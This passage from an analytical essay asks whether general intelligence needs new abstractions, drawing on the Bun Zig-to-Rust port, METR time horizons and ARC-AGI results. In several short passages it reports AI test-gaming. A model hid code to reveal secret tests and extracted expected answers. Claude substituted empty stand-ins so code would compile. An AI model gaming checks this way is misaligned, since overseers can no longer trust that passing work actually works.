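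The argument works for an agent that must be ready for anything, but it is weaker for one whose makers have already described most of what it will meet. Insects survive in the same open world with a small set of responses, and a language model starts with concepts from fields as different as chemistry and geopolitics. The argument does not establish how often such a model will meet something its concepts do not cover, or how badly it will then fail.

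The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge. He thinks people differ from other animals and from existing programs because they can create explanations, meaning accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does. He argues that explanations begin as guesses, which people criticise and improve, and that no one can derive them mechanically from observations. In his view, a mind that can create explanations can come to understand anything that any mind can, so he calls people "universal explainers".

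Deutsch's requirement is stricter than the one in premise 1. The concept of an orphaned payment could shorten an accountant's work without explaining anything. It would count as a new abstraction, but forming it would not make a system a universal explainer.

Slow learning is another reason to doubt that stored skill is enough for general intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after studying human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. One critic deliberately overestimated a professional's practice at 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is about 23 years of play, or less than 1/2,500 of AlphaStar's total. The critic argued that opponents change their tactics, so professionals who could play AlphaStar for a month would find its weaknesses, and it would learn far too slowly to keep up. When people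 say that someone can play StarCraft, they assume that the person can adjust to new tactics.

This is a better argument for Chollet's definition than for premise 1. One player might adapt quickly by switching between tactics she already knows, while another might form a new concept but take years to do it.

### Whether generality is all or nothing

Even if general intelligence requires new abstractions, the ability to form them might come in degrees. Ruthenis believes there is a threshold, and he compares it mainly to Turing-completeness, the capacity to carry out any computation, which a system either has or lacks. He thinks human thought is universal in the same way, because people can model any mathematical object and compress groups of objects into new ones. He regards the limits of human memory as quantitative limits that pen and paper can reduce.

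One of his main critics in the comments, who posts as cfoster0, objected that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, for example, is Turing-complete, but it consists only of a row of cells that are each on or off, and a rule for updating them. At each step, a cell ends up off if it and both its neighbours were on, if all three were off, or if only its left neighbour was on. Otherwise it ends up on. If the threshold for generality is similarly low, cfoster0 suggested, AI may have crossed it long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995.

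A system that is universal in theory can also be useless in practice. Rule 110, a cellular automaton, can in principle run any program, but nobody would write accounting software in it. As cfoster0 pointed out, AIXI plans with every possible model of the world, yet workable approximations of it have improved results far less than other advances have.

Cfoster0 doubted that a core of generality remained to be found. People once thought that mathematics, planning, strategy games, language and art all required one, but engineers built systems that could do each without it. On this view, humans pulled ahead of other animals because language let them pool what they learned and pass it on. This knowledge accumulated gradually, and its growth looks sudden only when compared with the length of history.

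Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that a system also needs a way of planning that works with any model it builds. Suppose a program could build an accurate model of a completely unfamiliar situation but chose its actions by rules learned elsewhere. The rules would not refer to anything in the new model, so the program would have to find out what to do by trial and error. Ruthenis thinks other animals are in this position. An animal that tastes a new fruit learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it, whereas a person can hear the rules of a new game and work out good moves before playing. He added that this kind of planning is useful only in a mind that already has a rich model of the world, so the small networks of 1995 would never have developed it.

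The reply deals with Rule 110, which by itself plans nothing, but does not show that planning with new concepts is all or nothing. Ruthenis says the ability inherits its sharp boundary from Turing-completeness, but an ability can have an all-or-nothing prerequisite and still come in degrees. Playing chess requires knowing the rules, for example, but people who know them vary widely in how well they play. Similarly, a planner might be able to accept any new concept in principle but use only simple ones well.

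Ruthenis's own argument about language models also depends on a matter of degree, because he objects that slot-filling may be an extremely inefficient way to reach generality. If inefficiency counts against language models, it should also count against anything else judged for general intelligence.

He argues that humans have crossed a threshold, on the evidence that they have never met anything they cannot model in principle. If humans lacked a general capacity, he would expect them to see octopuses, for instance, regularly succeed by methods no human could follow. A commenter asked how anyone would know if humans had met such a thing, since people cannot easily notice what they cannot conceive. Cfoster0 added that animal behaviour and the universe did seem incomprehensible at first, and that humans needed a great deal of accumulated work to understand them.

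A gradual change can still have an abrupt effect. Another commenter compared general intelligence to the geometric series *a* + *ar* + *ar*<sup>2</sup> + …, whose total rises from 2*a* to 10*a* as *r* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and becomes infinite when *r* reaches 1. Concept formation could work similarly. It would eventually stop if each new concept led a system to form fewer than one more on average, but could continue indefinitely if the average were above one.

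Ruthenis similarly says that a universal system becomes self-sustaining at the threshold, because it can build chains of its own abstractions without a trainer to correct it. A commenter replied that such feedback already exists, for example when AI helps researchers develop better AI, and that it is unclear why the new kind should be much more powerful. The series supports a tipping point but not an absolute difference between systems on either side of it, since a system just below the threshold would form nearly as many new concepts from each existing one as a system just above. Ruthenis also allows that a system's general component might be weak and little used at first. The system's behaviour would then change only slightly when it crossed the threshold, and outside tests could easily miss the change.

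### Inventing an abstraction and learning one

Very few people have devised a concept that others adopted, but nearly everyone learns concepts from other people. Premise 1 is much more demanding if it requires inventing concepts than if it only requires learning them.

Teachers can supply more or less of a concept. Defining "prime" for a student supplies nearly all of it, whereas a teacher who only sorts numbers into primes and the rest supplies evidence from which the student must work out the rule. According to Carey, children learning to count have to construct most of what the number words mean. Deutsch thinks all learners have to construct most of the meaning themselves, because even a student who hears a full definition has to guess what the teacher means and then correct the guess.

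Ruthenis thinks learning from others and inventing use the same machinery. He says a mind can benefit from a description of an abstraction only if it can build that abstraction and plan with it, so a species without general intelligence could not have language or culture. Cfoster0 thought language and culture alone explained the gap between humans and other animals, and that other animals also form new abstractions when a situation requires them. Another commenter asked why, in that case, so few species have developed anything like early human culture. One answer in the thread was that human hands are unusually good for using tools, so intelligence and culture helped humans more than they helped animals that could make less use of them.

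If learning a concept from a description is enough, a language model that plays an invented card game from its rules already has some general intelligence. Ruthenis would say that the model has only fitted the rules into structures it learned in training. But the student who hears the definition of a prime also already knows the concepts it is made of. To count the student as general and exclude the model, he needs a difference in what each does afterwards, such as whether it finds good strategies that the rules don't mention or uses the new concept to define others.

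If general intelligence requires inventing concepts, someone who only learned concepts from others would lack it, however many she mastered. Hardly anyone would accept that. Such a person may not exist, though, because everyday learning leaves many gaps for the learner to fill.

### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to this person and three other cases. Its last two rows give the answers that follow from Ruthenis's and Deutsch's views. One of the other cases is a person who cannot form new long-term memories. Henry Molaison (known to researchers as H.M.) could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, at age 27. His IQ remained normal, he could hold a conversation, and he improved at some motor skills with practice, even though he could not remember practicing.

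| Definition | Chess engine | Person who learns concepts but never invents any | Person who cannot form new long-term memories | Frozen model that keeps notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across all environments | Very low | Much higher, but limited where nobody can teach | Limited where success depends on distant events | Depends on how well it uses its notes |
| Efficiency of learning | Almost none | High, if the person learns quickly | High within a sitting, low for facts that take days to learn | Depends on how much experience it needs |
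| Performance and breadth | Superhuman but narrow | General | Broad, but poor at learning many new skills | General, if it can learn new skills |
| Human cognitive abilities | Close to 0 percent | Up to 100 percent, if able to infer rules in puzzles | About 90 percent at most | Below 100 percent, if its notes do not count as memory |
| Most economically valuable work | No | No | No | Yes, if it outperforms people at most such work |
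| New abstractions and planning | No | Yes, if learning uses the same machinery as inventing | Yes, unless the abstractions must last | Disputed |
| Creating explanations | No | Yes, since learning involves guessing | Yes, for as long as the person can hold them in mind | Only if it creates explanations |

Every definition excludes the chess engine, so that case does little to distinguish between them. Of the other three cases, the economic definition excludes all but the model, because no individual person outperforms the rest of humanity at most kinds of work. This definition describes how useful a system is to an economy, and we learn little from it about the trait that people share.

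Molaison's case is a problem for the view that general intelligence requires lasting abstractions. He could presumably have understood the definition of an orphaned payment and used it for a few minutes before forgetting it, but few people would deny that he was generally intelligent. Ruthenis considers nearly all humans generally intelligent, yet part of his case against language models is that they lack lasting adaptation.

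Ruthenis could say that Molaison's general intelligence lay in how he reasoned from moment to moment. But then a model that forms a concept and reasons with it inside a single context should qualify too, even if it loses the concept afterwards. Or Ruthenis could say that Molaison made up for his loss by writing things down, but then a model's notes should count too. Requiring lasting abstractions and refusing to count notes would exclude both Molaison and the model. Ruthenis would need some other difference to separate them, such as the quality of the concepts each can form.

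### Verbal and factual disagreement

One way to test whether a dispute is only about words is to stop using the disputed term and see what disagreement is left. Without the words "general intelligence", Willison and Ruthenis could agree that language models handle an enormous range of tasks. The question of whether Molaison qualifies would disappear, since everyone agrees about what he could and could not do, and so would the question of whether AGI begins at 90 or 100 percent on a list of human abilities.

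Ruthenis and cfoster0 would still disagree about what happens as AI systems improve. If forming concepts has a tipping point, the number of useful concepts that systems build on their own earlier ones should rise sharply at some stage; otherwise, it should grow steadily. They also disagree about whether learning a concept from a description and inventing one depend on the same mechanisms. If so, training that improves one ability should usually improve the other.

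Premise 1 is reasonable as a definition, and the ability it requires matters to any agent with limited computing power. But a definition cannot show how much a system can do without that ability. Two people could agree that a fixed-repertoire system is not an AGI and still disagree about whether it could run a company, design a weapon or escape human control.

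## How a fixed stock of abstractions can produce essays and engineering projects

How much a system can do without forming new abstractions depends on how much work consists of applying existing ones. Ruthenis thinks most work is of this kind, and he tries to explain why with a tree of problem-solving modules.

### One essay and one software project

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a tree of templates in which general templates call more specific ones and the prompt fills their slots. Ruthenis offers the tree as a way to imagine what happens inside a model, and doesn't claim that anyone has found one there.

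Suppose a student asks an AI system for a graduate essay on whether the gold standard made the Great Depression worse. The system starts with its most general template, for an argumentative essay, which has slots for a thesis, supporting claims, an objection and a reply. Because the question is about a cause, the system uses a second template within the first, for causal claims in history, with slots for a mechanism and a comparison. It takes the mechanism from economics: countries on gold could not freely expand their money supply, so prices fell and debts became harder to repay. It takes the comparison from stored facts. Britain left gold in 1931, France left in 1936, and countries that left earlier tended to recover earlier. Lower-level templates turn this into paragraphs and sentences.

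Perhaps nobody has ever written that exact essay. A model with 10,000 concepts can choose five of them in about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways, so it can keep producing new combinations indefinitely without forming new concepts. Most graduate essays require only such combinations, whether a student or a model writes them.

Suppose a dental clinic wants an online booking system. The template for a web application includes a database, a server program, some pages and a set of tests. The database part has its own template for bookings, and the model fills its slots with a dentist, a chair and a half-hour period. To prevent double bookings, the model uses a standard rule that makes the database reject a second entry for the same dentist and time. All of the resulting code is much like code the model has seen thousands of times. Ruthenis's test project differs because it includes a mathematical problem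 for which no template exists.

This method works on a wide range of tasks mainly because the training data is so broad. Because slots accept unfamiliar contents, it may even work for a programming language that a user has just designed. A large context can hold the clinic's existing files and the model's plan. People have also written down how to divide many kinds of work, so a model can split a long project into parts it can do. If a verifier can check those parts, the model can redo the ones that fail.

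### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a project takes 200 steps, a model does each step correctly 90 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the project. The chance of success is 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or about 7 in 10 billion. A verifier that checked only the finished project would hardly help, because the model would need about 1.4 billion complete attempts on average to succeed once.

Checking each step makes the project likely to succeed, even though the model is no better at any single attempt. If a perfect verifier checks each attempt and the model can make up to three independent attempts per step, it fails a step only when all three go wrong, which happens once in 1,000 steps. The chance of completing the project is then 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 82 percent. Most steps succeed the first time, so the whole project takes only about 222 attempts instead of 200.

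In practice, a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of AI ability measurements from the nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries help only with the tasks that have mixed results.

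Suppose that the model can never complete 1 step in 100, however often it tries, but still succeeds on 90 percent of first attempts. With three attempts per step, it completes the project about 12 percent of the time, and unlimited attempts raise this only to 13 percent. If Ruthenis is right, the model can never complete a step that needs a new concept, and one such step is enough to block a project.

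Verifiers also make mistakes. If the attempts are independent but the verifier accepts one wrong answer in ten, the chance of a fully correct project falls from 82 percent to about 9 percent. The project would still pass every check 86 percent of the time, so most projects that passed would contain an error. But few errors in real projects ruin the whole project, and a worker can go back to an earlier step when a later one exposes a mistake.

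### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), described using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. The original program was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments, and the translation took 11 days.

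Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. But Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is good evidence that the new version of Bun is in everyday use.

Sumner chose a close translation that kept the old design. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig correspond to patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Claude also compiled a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

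None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude treated as a list of tasks. They then turned to Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so could check either version of the program. On Linux, the tests make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and guessed that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

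Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. Early on, copies of Claude sharing a workspace ran commands that disrupted each other's unfinished work. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that caused errors. He dealt with both problems by changing the instructions, and generally corrected the process instead of fixing code by hand.

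The tests also missed some faults. Sumner counted 19 that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one case, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

A port is a nearly ideal task for a system with a fixed repertoire. The old program specified what the new one should do, its files already divided the work, and the compiler and tests checked the results. The guide came closest to being a new abstraction, because Claude wrote it down and copies of Claude used it throughout. However, it matched known patterns in one language to known patterns in another, and Sumner helped to devise it.

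The port's success therefore does not show whether Claude formed any new concepts. A better test would be to search Claude's notes for concepts it had defined itself, then repeat part of the work without them. Ellis and colleagues ran a similar test on DreamCoder by removing its ability to extend its library.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements cover many more tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the form

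P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

P is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task.

The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than the experts. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault.

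The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. But one of the paper's main authors has warned about how imprecise such estimates are (METR, 2026). The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

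In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its current suite had too few long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) reported in March that none took more than 30 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to use in estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. METR also had to estimate how long most of the longer tasks would take, because experts had not completed them.

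Cheating was a separate problem, and METR (2026) found more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. A verifier that a model can fool is worse than one that makes random errors, because retries give the model more chances to find the weakness.

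METR scores whether an agent completed a task, not which concepts it used. Someone repairing an unfamiliar system might have to form a concept of what is wrong with it, or might work through the standard checks. The tasks that an agent fails every time would be more informative than its average score. They would support Ruthenis's view if experts regularly had to invent a concept to solve them. If experts used ordinary methods, the agent would be failing for some other reason.

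### Where the mechanism should fail

A system with a fixed stock of abstractions should struggle when nobody has worked out how to divide up a task, when no verifier can check the parts, or when the system needs to notice that its plan has stopped serving the goal. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis describes real agency as staying on target even after a task has become very complicated to describe using the templates the system started with. A template can specify the next step, but it may not include a check on whether the whole plan still makes sense.

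METR has begun to test work of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

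Designing an evaluation has no standard recipe and no automatic check, so this failure fits the prediction but doesn't show which of those two gaps caused it. It also doesn't show that the model failed because it couldn't form concepts. People, too, find work harder without feedback, and a model that could form concepts might still be bad at judging which were worth having.

A test of realistic work gave even lower scores. The research firm SemiAnalysis set AI agents tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, with a limit of eight hours each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent, and that every model scored zero in law. Some finance tasks required the agent to find what it needed among thousands of files. Safety filters also blocked some of the work in fields such as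 biology and cybersecurity, which makes the reasons for failure hard to separate.

The empty stand-ins in the Bun port are a clearer case of a plan going wrong. The code compiled, as Sumner had asked, but it no longer did anything useful. When he noticed, he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. People can correct a failure of judgement by giving a fixed-repertoire system a rule it can follow, but only after someone has recognised the failure.

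Some long tasks need little judgement of this kind. When newer models got better at the video game *Pokémon*, apparently without training on it, Ruthenis argued that the game divides the work for the player and makes it hard to lose progress or get sidetracked. If so, length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A 200-step task with a fixed order may be easier than a 20-step task in which the third step reveals that the goal was wrong.

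### Ruthenis's predictions since March 2025

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis expected larger models to bring steeply diminishing returns. He also expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that were reliable on particular tasks but failed outside them. He thought language models could solve problems whose solutions were in their training data, and very similar problems, but not much else. He argued that people overestimated how far the models generalised because they had a poor idea of what the training data contained.

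Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond easily checked work has held up best. METR's November results show strong progress in coding but weakness in judgement. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case from records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. That is still progress, though, and Ruthenis had allowed only for a limited, one-time benefit outside easily checked work.

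The expectation of diminishing returns has been less accurate, at least for work that a program can check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's investigation inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that results on easily checked tasks might exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

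Ruthenis had anticipated evidence like this, predicting "meaningless benchmark jumps" that would not reflect real ability. He suspected that METR's original tasks were unrealistically tidy, and took METR's own list of how they differ from real work as confirmation. METR accepts much of this criticism, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. But the Bun port was real work on a large program. In March 2025, Ruthenis wrote that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and that their ability to handle complexity was improving poorly. The port is strong evidence against that forecast, at least where people can supply a plan and good tests.

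He also expected models to raise productivity mainly as tools for skilled people, and he called rumours of tenfold gains for programmers greatly overstated. Sumner's role fits the first claim, because he chose the approach and supervised the work. But if his guess that the port would otherwise have taken three engineers a year is right, it took about a hundredth of that human time, which does not fit the second claim. We can't infer much about programming in general from one unusually suitable project, and users' estimates are often unreliable. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR regarded their informal poll as very weak evidence.

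Another reason Ruthenis doubted that models contained any seed of generality was that they needed so much help. If the seed were there, he argued, even the crude programs of early 2023 that ran GPT-4 in a loop would have brought it out. The Bun port used a lot of help, including written guides, separate reviewers and strict rules. But human engineers use all of these too, and nobody takes code review as evidence that they lack general intelligence. His argument would be stronger if models needed kinds of help that people don't.

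One critic complained that the evidence Ruthenis said would change his mind would appear only once AGI had arrived. Another reader defended such demanding tests because AI might pass easier ones without general intelligence, as it had with chess. Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of reasoning to solve mathematics, but he said in advance that if mathematics were solved, his other predictions might fail too. AI systems have since produced many new mathematical results, though he regards them as conceptually stale.

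The deepest disagreement in the discussion was about what models learn from practice. One reader expected training on many different tasks to teach a general skill of pursuing long projects. Ruthenis expected each round of training to lengthen the tasks a model could handle by a fixed amount, and further gains to need steeply more computing power, because the model would never learn a compact method that works at any length. Longer time horizons are compatible with both views. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how much extra training each increase took, and whether practising long tasks in one field also made models better at them in unpractised fields.

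## What controlled tests show about current AI systems

Testing whether a model can form new abstractions requires problems that its training did not prepare it for, and these are hard to identify. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the game came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about strategy in the original for years. Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data to see how much of that advice it contains. Even with full access, researchers would have no agreed way to measure how much a problem differs from the data, because two games can share no words or pictures and still require the same strategy.

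Ruthenis acknowledged in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that outward behaviour settles the question only in extreme cases, such as a program that produces nothing but gibberish or one that has taken over the world. In other cases, researchers can get better evidence by testing models on problems that need very little knowledge, examining how a model reached its answer, or controlling its training data.

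### Puzzles with hidden rules

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require only ideas that people grasp early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle of this type, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, bases its official scores on unpublished puzzles, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers.

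The first version, ARC-AGI-1, tests whether a solver can infer a rule from a few examples. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best program in the 2024 competition reached about 54 percent. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on a similar set.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles tend to combine several rules or make a rule depend on something else in the grid. A puzzle might include a key in which a shape with one hole is red and a shape with two holes is blue, and the solver would have to recolour all the other shapes to match. The hard part is recognising that those two shapes are a key. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent, and in November 2026 its *Results* listed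 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent. Comparing the two scores exaggerates the progress, because competition entries have to run on very little computing power.

These scores show that models can infer many rules they have not seen before. They don't show that models form new abstractions, because the rule in each puzzle combines concepts that any language model already has, such as "top", "object" and "remove". The solver also doesn't have to keep the rule after the puzzle ends. A system with a fixed set of concepts could therefore get a perfect score if it was good at searching through combinations of them. Failure would not have shown that models can't form new abstractions either, since a model might have the right idea and misplace one cell.

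### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games, one of which is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games test whether a player can gather its own evidence and remember a discovery long enough to use it again.

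The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes. For each level, ARC Prize divides the median number of actions among people who finished it by the player's number, and squares the result. A player that takes twice as many actions as the median therefore gets a quarter of the credit.

People have beaten every game, but the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games, according to OpenAI's estimate from ARC Prize's records.

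When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest among leading models, at 0.37 percent, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. The table gives results, in percent, that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026.

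| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |

The last three models do well when a puzzle gives them examples, but almost completely fail when they have to discover the rules by acting. Finding the right evidence may be a separate skill from inferring a rule. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two setups, so some of the difference may come from how much each model could remember.

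### What a model can remember between moves

A harness is the program that connects a model to a game and controls what the model sees at each move. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

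The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says that Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the first result came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard harness.

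Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness. Its weights were the same in both setups, so the lower score doesn't mean that it couldn't learn the games. It learned them less reliably when it had to write down everything it would need later. Henry Molaison would have had a similar problem if he had played the games using a notebook to keep track of what he learned.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. Those runs presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

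Weak note-taking could still limit a system on projects too long to fit in any context, and it may reflect trouble choosing which patterns to name. But the gap between the harnesses is better evidence that the skill is unreliable than that it is missing. Astra's 62.7 percent is above the estimated average for human testers, though they played a different set of games. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, which may leave them with little practice at relying on notes alone.

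Astra's notes are more relevant to premise 1 than its scores are. While playing, it developed a shorthand for the parts of each game and the moves it planned. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Astra kept using this notation from move to move, which shortened its later reasoning. But most of these symbols stand for particular objects, positions and actions, so they are closer to "vulpnftj" than to the concept of a prime number.

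In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For the maze game, it first wrote a program for finding its way around, then one for combat and one for predicting the patrols. It also wrote a tool for checking its predictions against what happened. This looks more like DreamCoder's growing library. However, path-finding and simulation are standard programming techniques, and Astra could have built all of these tools by adapting familiar code. The evidence would be stronger if Astra defined a concept on one level and used it to build a further concept on a different level.

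Astra also needed little experience of each game. Under the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But the action count excludes any practice during training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include, and outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra had played in training. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

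### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct answer also may not show how a model reached it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve puzzles and explain their rules in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The group, which includes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 simple ARC-style puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and compared them with people from an earlier study.

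The researchers classified each rule as using the intended concept, fitting the examples in some other way, or being wrong. For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers only encoded the picture as text, so no person looking at the picture would have used them.

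When o3 received the puzzles as text and could run code, it solved 76 percent, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, against about 7 percent for people. The true difference may be smaller, because the rules for another 19 percent of people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26 percent. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they could not mistakenly base a rule on the numbers that represented colours in the text version.

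When the models received pictures instead of text, their accuracy fell sharply, but their ability to state the rules fell less. Given pictures, o3 produced the right grid for 29 percent of puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 percent. Accuracy can therefore understate as well as overstate what a model has understood.

An unintended rule can still be an abstraction. "The two smallest objects" is as general a concept as "the top and bottom objects", and it would be the right one in a different puzzle. The study shows that models often use different patterns than people do, and that some of these patterns depend on irrelevant details of the format. It doesn't show whether models can form concepts they lacked before.

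The same group also tested how much a model depends on a familiar format by replacing the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 percent to 17 in one run and 13 in the other. The researchers suspect that models have trained on so many ARC puzzles that they have come to rely on the digits. Some of the drop might instead come from the way models split strings of punctuation into pieces. In either case, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so familiarity with the digits accounts for only a small part of that score.

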